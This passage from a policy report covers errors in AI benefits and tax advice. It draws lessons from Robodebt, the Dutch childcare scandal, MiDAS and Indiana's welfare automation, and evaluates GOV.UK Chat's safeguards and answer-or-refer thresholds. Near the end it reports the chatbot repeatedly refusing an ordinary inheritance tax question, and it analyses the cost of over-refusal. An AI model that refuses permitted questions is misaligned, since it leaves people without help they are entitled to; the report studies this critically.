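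That reasoning would be harder to apply to ChatGPT, because Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own fares on its own website. A small tribunal's decision also doesn't bind American courts. But a legal aid charity that runs an assistant for tenants would be in much the same position as Air Canada, since it invites people to rely on its answers. Strict liability for wrong answers might therefore discourage charities, which have little money to pay damages, more than the companies that build the models.

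## What automated government decisions show about who bears errors

Nobody has a list of the people AI assistants have misled about benefits, but governments have records of people their own automated systems wronged. Inquiries, auditors, courts and economists have closely examined four of these systems: Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefits system in the Netherlands, MiDAS in Michigan and a privatized welfare system in Indiana. None used a language model, and only the Dutch one relied on machine learning, but they are still the best evidence of what happens when a system repeats a mistake many times and poor people have to notice it and prove it wrong.

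### Robodebt and the averaging error

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a scheme now known as Robodebt to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The scheme compared the earnings people had declared while on benefits with those their employers had reported to the tax office. People declared their earnings for each fortnight, because benefits depended on fortnightly income, but employers reported one total for the year or for the period of the job.

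In 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, described how the scheme filled this gap. The government told people to explain any discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or their explanation was insufficient, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed a benefit for the second half. His employer reported the total as a full year's pay. For simplicity, assume the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar he earned above A$100 in that fortnight.

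| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights (working) | Last 13 fortnights (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| What he earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging showed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | None claimed | A$50 |

He had truthfully declared no income while on the benefit, but now appeared to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight. The system would calculate a debt of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435.

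Averaging would have worked if he had earned the same amount all year, or if his employer had reported the right dates and his pay had been steady between them. The method failed mostly for people with irregular work. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, adds that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Although the scheme applied one rule to everyone, it was wrong more often for some groups than for others.

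Before Robodebt, staff examined a person's file and could ask the employer for details. They reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each year of earnings. The new scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, roughly 14 times as many per year. It could handle that many only because recipients now had to do the checking. Some of these earnings were from five years before, and nobody had warned recipients to keep their payslips.

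The government had good reason to expect errors. If the scheme repeated the results of its pilot, about 60% of its interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

Some people couldn't respond to the agency's letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The agency was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people from the scheme or give them extra help, but it applied the markers on their files inconsistently, and many lapsed. When someone didn't respond, the agency fell back on averaging, so the people least able to respond were the most exposed to the faulty calculation.

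The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, presumably because many people had not yet paid the debts that the government canceled. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. These payments could not undo all the harm. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people with alleged Robodebt debts who had died by suicide.

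### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, discrimination affected whom officials investigated, and a harsh rule determined how much those people lost. The tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it scored applications for risk using a model that learned from past cases, and officials checked those with high scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had broken the law by including whether applicants had Dutch nationality among the model's indicators. A low income could also raise the score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials got no explanation of why an application had scored high.

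Parents also had to pay part of the childcare bill. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority often demanded the whole year's allowance back. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid €400 of her share might have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also refused normal repayment plans to many parents they suspected of fraud or gross negligence.

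A fairer model would have distributed the investigations differently, so that fewer of the parents who had to repay everything were poor or foreign. The repayment rule would have stayed in place, because the model did not create it.

A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the Dutch government resigned the next month. It promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each. By 2025 officials had recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims, but many were still waiting for full compensation for their losses.

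### MiDAS and the people who never appealed

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency went further than the Dutch tax authority and let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide that people had committed fraud. According to a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court, MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using, and could treat a failure to answer within ten days as fraud. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, some from as far back as 2007.

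Michigan later admitted that it had failed to have a person check the computer's conclusions and had added large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). The state's unemployment agency then reviewed 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that it reversed 85% of the findings. According to IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, the 85% applies only to the roughly 40,000 findings that the computer made alone, and 44% of the other 22,600 or so, which involved a person, were wrong. Having a person involved may have roughly halved the error rate, although the two sets of cases may also have differed in other ways.

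MiDAS's errors also appear to have fallen on many people who didn't appeal. When people did appeal, the fraud finding stood only 8% of the time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That rate alone doesn't show how many of the others were innocent, because innocent people may have been more likely to appeal. But the later review covered everyone and still reversed most of the findings, so unless nearly everyone had appealed, a large share of those who didn't must have been innocent. The state auditor found that the agency had failed to notify people properly, so many probably didn't know they had anything to appeal.

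Compensation reached only some of the people affected. The agency announced $20.8 million in refunds in 2017, and Michigan later settled a class action for $20 million. The settlement covered only people whose money was first taken on or after March 9, 2015, a cutoff based on a six-month deadline for giving notice of claims against the state. The lawyers' list of eligible people had about 8,100 names, out of some 40,000 whom the system had accused, according to the AI Incident Database. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 3,000 plaintiffs are sharing the money. If both figures are right, well over half of the eligible people may never have claimed.

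There seems to be no published breakdown by education, language or income of the people MiDAS accused. All of them had claimed unemployment benefits, so many presumably had little money to spare when the state started seizing their wages and tax refunds.

### Indiana and the people who lost benefits

Indiana offers the best evidence on who loses, because only part of the state got a new system. Starting in October 2007, the state and IBM replaced local caseworkers in 59 of Indiana's 92 counties with a website and call centers. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used welfare records linked to tax data to compare these counties with most of the others before and after the change. The comparison is convincing because SNAP enrollment had followed almost the same path in both groups for 18 years.

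A year after the change, the automated counties had 15% fewer people on SNAP than they would otherwise have had. They had 24% fewer on TANF, which provides cash to poor families with children, and 4% fewer on Medicaid. Some of the people missing from the rolls may have been ineligible, but many of the losses were surely mistakes. The number of unprocessed documents rose from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 in early 2009. Call center workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended denials to make their work look more timely. One woman lost her benefits because she missed a phone interview while in the hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had called to explain.

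According to the ACLU, whose Indiana branch sued over the denials, applicants had to send in as many as 20 to 30 documents, and the state would reject an application if one was missing. Under that rule, even if each of 25 documents had only a 1% chance of getting lost, 22% of applicants would lose at least one and face rejection.

Wu and Meyer also looked at who left SNAP and who joined it in the automated counties, compared with the other counties:

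| | People leaving SNAP | People joining SNAP |
|---|---|---|
| Income over three years | 7.9% lower | 8.9% lower |
| Years of education | 0.8% fewer | 2.0% fewer |
| Disability rate | 5.1% higher | 6.7% higher |
| Benefit per person | 3.6% higher | 8.1% higher |

The similar results in the two columns have opposite meanings. People who left were poorer and more often disabled, so the system was pushing out those who needed help most. People who joined were also poorer, so the applicants who gave up or failed were relatively well off. Wu and Meyer argue that hassle screens out both the least and the most needy, and that the least needy are more common among new applicants and the most needy among people renewing.

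If that is right, an assistant's mistakes about renewals will tend to hurt poorer people than its mistakes about first applications do. But the difference in education is only 0.8%, or about a month for someone with 12 years of schooling, so Indiana is much better evidence about poverty and disability than about literacy.

The frequency of required paperwork also mattered. Among people who received all three benefits before the change, TANF enrollment fell by 11.5% and SNAP by 4.2%, while Medicaid barely changed. Because these were the same people, their abilities can't explain the difference. TANF required a renewal every six months, and Medicaid generally every twelve. From January 2027, most states must renew Medicaid every six months for adults who gained coverage through the Affordable Care Act's expansion, which doubles the number of renewals at which they could lose coverage.

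Indiana canceled IBM's contract in December 2009 and brought back more contact with local caseworkers. SNAP enrollment mostly recovered, but four years later Medicaid enrollment was still 2% lower in the counties that had used the system. The state later won damages from IBM in court. Applicants brought a class action that led to a 2012 ruling that the state's notices were unlawful, but they had sued to change the state's practices rather than to recover money.

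### Why the errors lasted so long

Indiana's notices made mistakes very hard to contest. A typical notice gave "Failure to cooperate in verifying income" as the reason for a denial, without naming the missing document. A person who had mailed a payslip that the call center lost would not know whether to send it again, send something else or appeal.

In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court held that the state had to give the specific facts behind a denial. It relied on a 1974 federal decision in which the court reasoned that people tend to assume the government's calculations are correct. Without an explanation, that court wrote, "many of the mistakes that will inevitably be made will stand uncorrected".

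*Digital universal credit system breaches principles of law*, a 2023 summary of research by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, reports that when officials changed a past decision about Britain's universal credit, the claimant's online account showed only the new decision. Claimants therefore couldn't compare the two to check whether a debt was right. The online form also didn't ask about some circumstances that entitle people to more money, so claimants had to know the rules well enough to raise these themselves.

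In one of CPAG's cases, limited English made a small mistake expensive. A mother of four had recorded the wrong rate of disability benefit for one child, which made no difference to her universal credit. Officials asked her to correct it, but she missed the message because English was not her first language. The system then stopped paying her for all four children, which cost her about £1,500 a month for three months. A welfare rights adviser eventually got it fixed. A single case that an adviser chose to report can't show how common such losses are, and people without advisers are less likely to appear in CPAG's files.

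Staff could have caught more of the errors if their employers had let them. A worker at Australia's benefits agency told a journalist in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. The minister's office dismissed the claims, but the agency later added a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid. In Indiana, workers were no longer assigned specific families. They took tasks from a computerized queue, and callers got a different person each time, so nobody was likely to notice that a family had sent the same document three times.

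Sometimes staff couldn't explain the system themselves. Lawyer Kevin De Liban successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut home care for people on Medicaid. He told Axios that for more than a year and a half, the state had nobody who could explain how the algorithm worked.

Agencies also treated evidence of a general fault as a series of individual problems. Australia's administrative tribunal ruled against income averaging many times during Robodebt, but the scheme continued. A person who appealed might win, but others with the same kind of debt usually had no way to find out. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions that raise important legal points. When people with alleged debts died by suicide, the government sometimes reviewed the individual case but not the scheme.

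An agency that judges an automated system by its complaints can miss errors affecting people who don't complain. It will mostly hear from people who understood the decision letter, doubted it and knew where to write. The Robodebt and MiDAS records don't seem to show how appeal rates varied with education or English proficiency, so the size of this bias is unknown.

### Does the comparison with AI assistants hold?

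Automated government decisions and assistant errors are most alike where people have to find the error themselves, because a Robodebt letter and a confidently worded chatbot answer both appear authoritative. However, Robodebt could take money from someone's benefits and tax refund, and MiDAS could lead to seized wages. An assistant can't do either, and someone who doubts its answer can ignore it or ask a friend, an adviser or a different assistant. A single wrong answer from an assistant should therefore do less damage on average than a single wrong government decision, although someone wrongly discouraged from making a claim can lose just as much as someone whose claim is wrongly denied.

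An AI assistant's errors are harder to correct. Michigan could review 62,784 fraud findings because each one had a name and a file. People whom an assistant wrongly discourages from applying leave no such file, and they are unlikely to find one another and bring a class action. An AI company that stores conversations could in principle search for the wrong answer and alert everyone who received it, but no company appears to have done this for advice about benefits.

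Assistants' errors are also more scattered than Robodebt's, which came from applying one formula to everyone. An assistant may give different answers to two people who ask the same thing in different words. That limits how many people any one mistake reaches, but makes a pattern of errors harder to see.

The exception is a mistake that a model makes consistently, such as relying on an outdated rule. About 36 million Americans receive SNAP. If 1% of them asked the same assistant about that rule, 360,000 people would get the wrong answer, nearly as many as the 381,000 who received Robodebt refunds. Many would ignore the answer or discover the mistake in time. But no official would have approved the mistake, and no minister would have to answer for it in an inquiry.

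Assistants might also have helped the victims of these systems. One could have explained averaging to an Australian who didn't know where his debt came from, and helped him write an appeal. It could have done less for the applicant in Indiana, because the letter didn't name the missing document. An assistant could only have guessed, and a confident guess might have sent her looking for the wrong document.

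### How states use AI in eligibility work now

Many states already use AI to run benefits programs, mostly to support staff. A survey of state Medicaid officials found that 22 states were using AI, 15 of them for eligibility and enrollment (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026, *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*). Seven states used it to help workers find policy information, and five to extract details such as income from documents. Thirteen had website chatbots. Florida didn't respond. The survey was about Medicaid, so these figures don't cover AI that states use only for SNAP.

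Older automation may still be the bigger risk. In 44 states, the system automatically closes a case around the renewal date if it has no record of a reply. If the reply is still waiting to be processed, the person loses coverage, just as people in Indiana did. To prevent this, 38 states now flag replies however they arrive, up from 33 in 2025.

Six states (Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma) plan to use AI for Medicaid's new work requirements, according to a survey by the health policy organization KFF and Georgetown University. New Mexico intends to use it to help verify pay stubs, volunteer timesheets and class schedules, and to find people who are exempt, Kiowa County Press reports in *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI*. This could spare people a lot of paperwork. State officials in focus groups for *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States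 Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) worried that many vendors' products are untested, and estimated that data matching could settle 60% to 80% of current enrollees' cases. The remaining 20% to 40% of enrollees would have to prove their own case, and they may well include many people with irregular or informal work, the kind of people Robodebt misjudged.

For SNAP, states mainly want AI to find payment errors. Michigan's health and human services department has a tool that helps staff read cases line by line before benefits go out (Daily Press, *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). Nevada has hired the software company SAS to help reduce its error rate (SAS, 2026). In Florida, Democratic lawmakers have had to ask the state how it plans to use AI for the same purpose (Sexton, *Florida Dems press DeSantis administration for details about AI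 contract for SNAP*, 2026).

These tools are quite different from MiDAS if a worker really reviews each case and can overrule the software. But the financial incentive is worrying. Blake explains in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that most states with a payment error rate of at least 6% will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of benefits. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025. This rate counts overpayments and underpayments, but not wrongful denials, including those over paperwork. Overpaying the mother in the earlier example by $108 a month can therefore raise a state's error rate, while demanding so much proof that she gives up and loses $635 a month doesn't change it. A tool that lowers the official error rate could leave more eligible people without benefits.

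Federal oversight of AI in SNAP exists, but little of what it has found is public. According to *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024), by APHSA, an association of state human services agencies, USDA required states in January 2024 to get its approval for any use of AI in SNAP, as a waiver or a demonstration project. In 2025 USDA revised the guidance, which now describes the kinds of automation that states must report as a major change. A January 2026 notice, summarized by PolicyRisk, covers the data states must submit about such changes, from the quarter before a pilot until a year after full implementation. States must separately report the effects on households with elderly or disabled members. There seems to be no similar requirement for people with limited English or low literacy, so a system could fail them without this appearing in the federal data.

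The Royal Commission recommended that Australian agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make their algorithms available to independent experts. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and ease of use. Axios notes that AI developers in the US don't have to explain how their products work, and many argue that this information is proprietary.

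Amanda Renteria, who runs Code for America, told Axios that states should try out AI in small counties and watch for sudden drops in eligibility. That is sensible advice, but someone also has to act on the results. Indiana started with 12 mostly rural counties, where the share of people on SNAP fell by 10% within six months. The state extended the system to 27 more counties after only five months, and to another 20 two months later.

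## Safeguards in the assistant itself

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, has most of the safeguards people recommend for AI advice. It answers only from official guidance, asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, links to its sources, warns that it can be wrong and sometimes declines to answer. Most of its answers are accurate, but the published results don't show whether the safeguards work for people who read poorly or speak little English.

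### How GOV.UK Chat answers a question

People use the chatbot in a phone app. When someone types a question, software checks it for personal details such as card numbers. A language model then classifies it as a greeting, a request for advice, or something that official guidance covers. If guidance covers it, the system looks for GOV.UK passages with a similar meaning, giving more weight to current and authoritative pages, and the model writes an answer from those passages. A final check blocks drafts that give advice or fall short on tone or quality.

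*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS) team that built the chatbot, says the chatbot should give a partial answer, or none, when the guidance has gaps. GDS considers either better than misleading someone.

GDS rated 76% of GOV.UK Chat's answers as accurate in its earliest benchmark and now rates 90% as accurate, according to its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The test is fairly strict, because assessors, who include subject experts and automated tools, count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed were incomplete rather than false. Better AI models account for some of the improvement, and GDS hasn't published how much each safeguard contributed.

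The chatbot answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those answers, then of every 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 get none.

More than 10,000 people took part in GDS's two pilots, but GDS published no results by literacy, first language or income. GDS also watched 12 people from three "user segments" use the app, but did not report how the segments differed. Its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) gives no newer accuracy figure, though it mentions work to help people with little experience of AI ask their first question.

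### A first line that could mislead

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which campaigns on tax for people with low incomes, put common tax questions to the GOV.UK chatbot in May 2026. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer to a question about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. The chatbot gave the correct £10,000 threshold and added that other factors could still require a return.

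It also got one question plainly wrong, answering that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The tax system generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

LITRG's tester mentioned a £33,000 pension and asked whether a "heating payment", meaning the winter fuel payment, had to be repaid. The chatbot said no, which is right if the pension is the person's only income. But the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, so someone who also earned £3,000 from a part-time job would have to repay the money. Later in its answer, the chatbot suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance.

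An assessor reading the whole answer might reasonably call it accurate. LITRG worries that some people will read only the first line, and slow readers seem more likely to do so. If so, an accuracy score based on complete answers will overstate the accuracy of what slow readers take in, even though everyone is shown the same answer.

LITRG found lower accuracy on tax than GDS's 90%, but it gives no figure and acknowledges that its sample was much smaller. Its testers were also tax specialists, so they could spot errors that most users would miss.

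### Official guidance as the only source

An assistant that relies on official guidance should make fewer errors from outdated or irrelevant web pages. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading general chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. GOV.UK Chat has an advantage with recent changes because whenever GOV.UK publishes or updates a page, it sends that page to the chatbot's search index.

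But the chatbot can't answer from the tax authority's detailed manuals because it doesn't use them, as Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes in its account of the LITRG tests. The chatbot can also find the right page and leave out an important part. When a journalist at the consumer organization Which? asked about tax on rental income, it gave the tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline, but didn't mention that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses.

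Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (March 2025) reports a similar pattern with American benefits. Georgetown University researchers gave GPT-4o the official SNAP manuals of six states and asked it to summarize the rules or explain what would determine someone's eligibility. Its answers averaged about 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy but only 2.4 for completeness. The two people who scored the answers were not experts in the states' policies, and newer models may well do better.

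When the researchers asked who was eligible for SNAP in Georgia, the model replied that people had to be aged 53 to 59, already receiving SNAP and enrolled in a voluntary work program. It had apparently found a passage about a narrow group and treated it as the general rule. A 35-year-old who believed this would not apply for benefits. A link to the state's manual would make the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

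Retrieval helped much more when the researchers asked for specific facts. They had GPT-4o fill in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. It got none of the income or asset limits right without the manuals, but with them it got everything right except one category of rule in each state. At least one of those errors occurred because the relevant text was missing from the material the model could search, and the model gave a wrong value instead of leaving a blank.

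Agencies could reduce such failures by publishing their rules in a form that software can read. Georgia's SNAP manual came as many separate PDFs, which the researchers had to merge. California's Medicaid plan included scanned pages with revoked policies crossed out in pen. A model that reads only the text could easily treat a crossed-out rule as current.

Vals AI suggests that states also publish an "llms.txt" file, which lists the pages AI systems should treat as authoritative and specifies when they should send people to a hotline. Only two US states or territories, including Maryland, have one. The file helps only if AI companies' systems follow it. But unlike most of the other safeguards here, better official pages could help people who ask a free general chatbot.

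### Asking before answering

Follow-up questions can reduce errors that come from missing facts, and in the revised SNAP results they helped far more than web search did. GDS added follow-up questions after noticing that its chatbot couldn't confidently answer some queries because of their wording. It hasn't reported what the answer rate was before the change.

The winter fuel question shows a limit of this approach. GDS designed the feature for ambiguous questions. This question was clear but left out a needed fact, and LITRG doesn't mention the chatbot asking for it. A single follow-up, "Do you have any other income?", would have settled the matter. LITRG advises users to give as much information as possible, but that is hard for people who don't know which information matters.

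Asking more questions also gives people more messages to read and answer. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a trade-off between accuracy and conversation length. Its assistant, ProADA, has a language model turn eligibility rules into code, then uses the gaps in the person's data to decide what to ask next. This raised its score to 55.6 out of 100 on a test of eligibility for overlapping benefits, with nearly the same number of exchanges. A perfect score would mean identifying every benefit people qualified for and no others, so ProADA was still far from reliable.

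### Putting the rules in code

A language model can use ordinary software to apply the rules. The model would turn a person's description into facts such as income and household size, pass them to the software, and explain the result. The software would always calculate the same SNAP benefit from the same facts, and experts could check its rules line by line.

The system that Simpson and colleagues are developing works along these lines. Language models read official sources and draft the rules as code, and conventional software applies them. This prevents the errors that the researchers found language models make with exceptions to exceptions, but not mistakes in the drafted rules or in the facts about the person. If the software has no record that the woman in Kansas promised to repay her brother, it will wrongly count his money as income every time.

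The Georgetown researchers tested the drafting step by asking GPT-4o to write code that decides who must register for work under Georgia's SNAP rules. With brief instructions, the program crashed because it used a fact it had never collected. Detailed instructions worked best, but the output was still only partly correct.

The researchers also tried working in stages, from a summary to an outline to code. The summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The outline exempted every caregiver without checking whom they cared for. The final program didn't run. A program that did run with such a mistake would give the same wrong answer to everyone in that situation.

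These experiments tested whether a model can write the rules, not whether a chatbot works better when it uses correct rules. Current models are much better at writing code, but someone would still have to check each rule against the law and update it when the law changes. The Georgetown researchers reported that no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source, so outside developers have to reconstruct rules that the state has already programmed.

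A simpler option is to send people to calculators that already exist. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the government's announcement of GOV.UK Chat, mentions links to a benefits eligibility checker and calculators for childcare and maternity pay. This avoids new errors in applying the rules, but the person has to leave the chat and fill in another form.

### Plain language that keeps the conditions

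The winter fuel answer would need only a few more words to be safe: "No, unless other income takes your total above £35,000." Someone who reads only that sentence will learn the condition that matters. Plain language often fails because the writer removes a condition along with the jargon, as models did with some plainly worded health questions. It also fails if the condition doesn't appear until the fourth paragraph.

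A change that GDS is considering could make this worse. GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and the change would show people the beginning of an answer before the rest is ready. People liked this in tests, but a misleading first line would appear alone for several seconds, and some people would stop reading there. GDS would also have to redesign some of its guardrails.

GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that people liked being able to ask questions in plain English, but this doesn't show that they understood the answers. GDS designed the app to work with larger text and screen readers, but those features help people who have trouble seeing the words, rather than people who have trouble understanding them.

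### Why GOV.UK Chat doesn't translate

GOV.UK Chat has no translation feature, although its language model could translate. According to Which?, the government can't yet guarantee accurate translations and thinks errors would make the tool less reliable. The concern is reasonable, especially for languages in which models perform worse.

But people will probably translate the answers anyway. Suppose that 90% of the English answers are accurate and that a translation tool preserves the meaning of 95% of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 86% of the translated answers will be right, whether the translation happens inside the app or in another one. Leaving translation out of the app protects the government from responsibility for the errors, but it protects users only if they find something better, such as a bilingual adviser.

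Errors in an official translation could do more harm, because people might trust it more. The government could limit that risk by adding one language at a time, after bilingual benefits specialists have checked a sample of answers. It could also show the English text next to the translation, so a relative or adviser could compare them. In the meantime, the chatbot could link to official translations of GOV.UK pages where they exist.

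### Warnings and source links

Warnings can help people catch mistakes, but they don't make answers more accurate. GOV.UK Chat warns people on its opening screens that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check its answers. Each answer links to the pages it is based on. The Government Digital Service found that people appreciated the links, but it hasn't published how many people opened them or caught a mistake by doing so. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people rarely opened a chatbot's links.

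GDS has shortened its warnings, cutting three introductory messages in the app to one. That should help people who read slowly, but they still have to check the answers themselves, which is the hard part. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) adds another thing to remember by advising users to clear old messages before changing the subject, so that answers are more accurate.

The safeguards depend heavily on this checking. DSIT, the government department that includes GDS, published an official record of the 2025 test version. The only reviewer named in the record's section on human review is the user. Under the terms of use, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), users are "responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers."

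A warning can also make a mistake harder to correct. Which? explains that the British tax authority may be bound by its own wrong advice only if the person relied on it reasonably and enforcing the law would be extremely unfair. Because the app repeatedly tells people to check its answers, they are unlikely to get a penalty canceled by blaming the chatbot.

In the example from the first section, Group B had a catch rate of 30% and a correction rate of 25%, which left 105 mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a warning raised the catch rate to 40% but reduced the correction rate to 10%, because officials blamed people for not checking. The number of uncorrected mistakes would rise slightly, to 108. These numbers are invented, and most corrections don't depend on who was to blame, but an agency shouldn't assume that a warning can only help.

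GOV.UK Chat could do more to correct mistakes after people have read them. It keeps a user's conversation history for 90 days and its own logs for 12 months. If GDS discovered that an answer about winter fuel payments was wrong, it could search the logs and post a correction in the affected conversations. The service stores chats separately from login identities, so this might take some new engineering. GDS has described monitoring for bad answers, but apparently no way of telling the people who received them.

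None of these tests shows how the safeguards work for weak readers. GDS reports overall results, LITRG and Which? had their own staff ask the questions, and the Georgetown researchers scored answers without involving any benefits applicants.

### When an assistant should decline to answer

An assistant that is unsure can decline to answer and refer the person elsewhere. General models rarely do this, although the ones Majithia and colleagues tested declined more often when given sample answers. GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of questions within its scope unanswered.

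The right amount of caution depends on what happens to the person in each case. Let G be the gain from a right answer, L the loss from a wrong one and R the value of a referral. If the assistant's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p × G − (1 − p) × L on average. That is better than a referral only if

p > (R + L) / (G + L)

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −4 and a referral is worth 0.2, because many people who are referred never get through to anyone. The assistant should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 4.2 / 5, or 84%. If a wrong answer is worth −9, as it might be in an immigration case, the threshold rises to 92%.

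The table shows how the threshold changes with the quality of the referral.

| Where the referral leads | Wrong answer costs 4 | Wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser who usually helps (R = 0.6) | 92% | 96% |
| A helpline that sometimes answers (R = 0.2) | 84% | 92% |
| A helpline that nobody answers (R = 0) | 80% | 90% |
| A wasted day off work (R = −0.5) | 70% | 85% |

If nobody answers the helpline, the assistant should answer more questions, including some it is less sure about. The people with the least help will then get more wrong answers. Answering is still better for them than leaving them with no help, but improving the helpline would be better than either.

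The harm from a wrong answer also depends on who receives it. Suppose a correct answer has a value of 1, a referral 0.2 and an uncorrected mistake −8. People in Group A catch 60% of mistakes and get half of the rest corrected, so a wrong answer does them 1.6 units of harm on average. People in Group B catch fewer mistakes and get fewer of the rest corrected, so their average is 4.2. The assistant should then answer instead of referring only when it is at least about 69% sure for Group A and 85% sure for Group B. If it is 75% sure, it should answer people in Group A and refer people in Group B. It usually can't tell which group a person belongs to, and guessing from their spelling would cause other problems. An agency that serves many people like those in Group B should probably use the higher threshold for everyone.

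The rule needs an estimate of accuracy for each question, which is hard to get. GOV.UK Chat's average accuracy of 90% would meet a threshold of 84%, but an average can combine questions it nearly always gets right with others it usually gets wrong. The Georgetown researchers found that chatbots often sounded confident when they were wrong, so tone is a poor guide to accuracy. Developers could instead measure accuracy by topic and set a stricter threshold for topics where errors are common or especially harmful.

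Refusing too often also does harm. Suppose an assistant is 88% likely to be right, and a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer −4 and a referral to a helpline 0.2. Answering is then worth 0.4 points on average, twice as much as referring. An assistant that answers only when it is at least 92% likely to be right would still refuse. If the helpline doesn't answer, the person loses the full 0.4 points.

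The Which? journalist asked GOV.UK Chat several times how to reduce inheritance tax, rewording the question when it refused. It kept refusing, saying that it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer, and that its draft might be unclear or misleading. Few people with low incomes need help with inheritance tax, but many need to know whether to appeal a decision or report a change. If a filter wrongly blocks these questions as requests for advice, people who have trouble rewording them may give up. Some may take "I can't answer that" to mean that they don't qualify.

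Whoever sets the threshold should also have a reason to avoid both guessing too often and refusing too often. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) imagines an organization that pays for its tax assistant's errors. Its calculation adds up the cost of wrong answers and charges $270 for each refusal (R = −$270 in the terms used above), roughly what it costs an average American to file a tax return. Such an organization would lose money from either kind of mistake, whereas with GOV.UK Chat most of the harm from both falls on users.

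An assistant can often do better than guess or refuse by asking for the missing fact or suggesting a course of action that is safe whichever rule applies. In the Missouri conversation that Vals AI published, the assistant advised the client to plan for the stricter rule and gave her the number of the state office that could confirm which one applied. The client, played by another model, replied that she couldn't call during business hours. The assistant then listed conflicting opening hours from several sources and suggested that she write a letter and upload it to the state's website.

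## Passing people to human helpers

Referring someone to a human helper is useful only if the helper does better than the assistant would have, and the helper may well be using an AI tool too. In the most relevant experiment, benefits caseworkers who saw a wrong AI suggestion usually gave a wrong answer, even to questions that most caseworkers could answer unaided. Reviewers in other trials caught more mistakes, mainly when they could check the AI's work against documents they had on hand.

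### What caseworkers did with wrong suggestions

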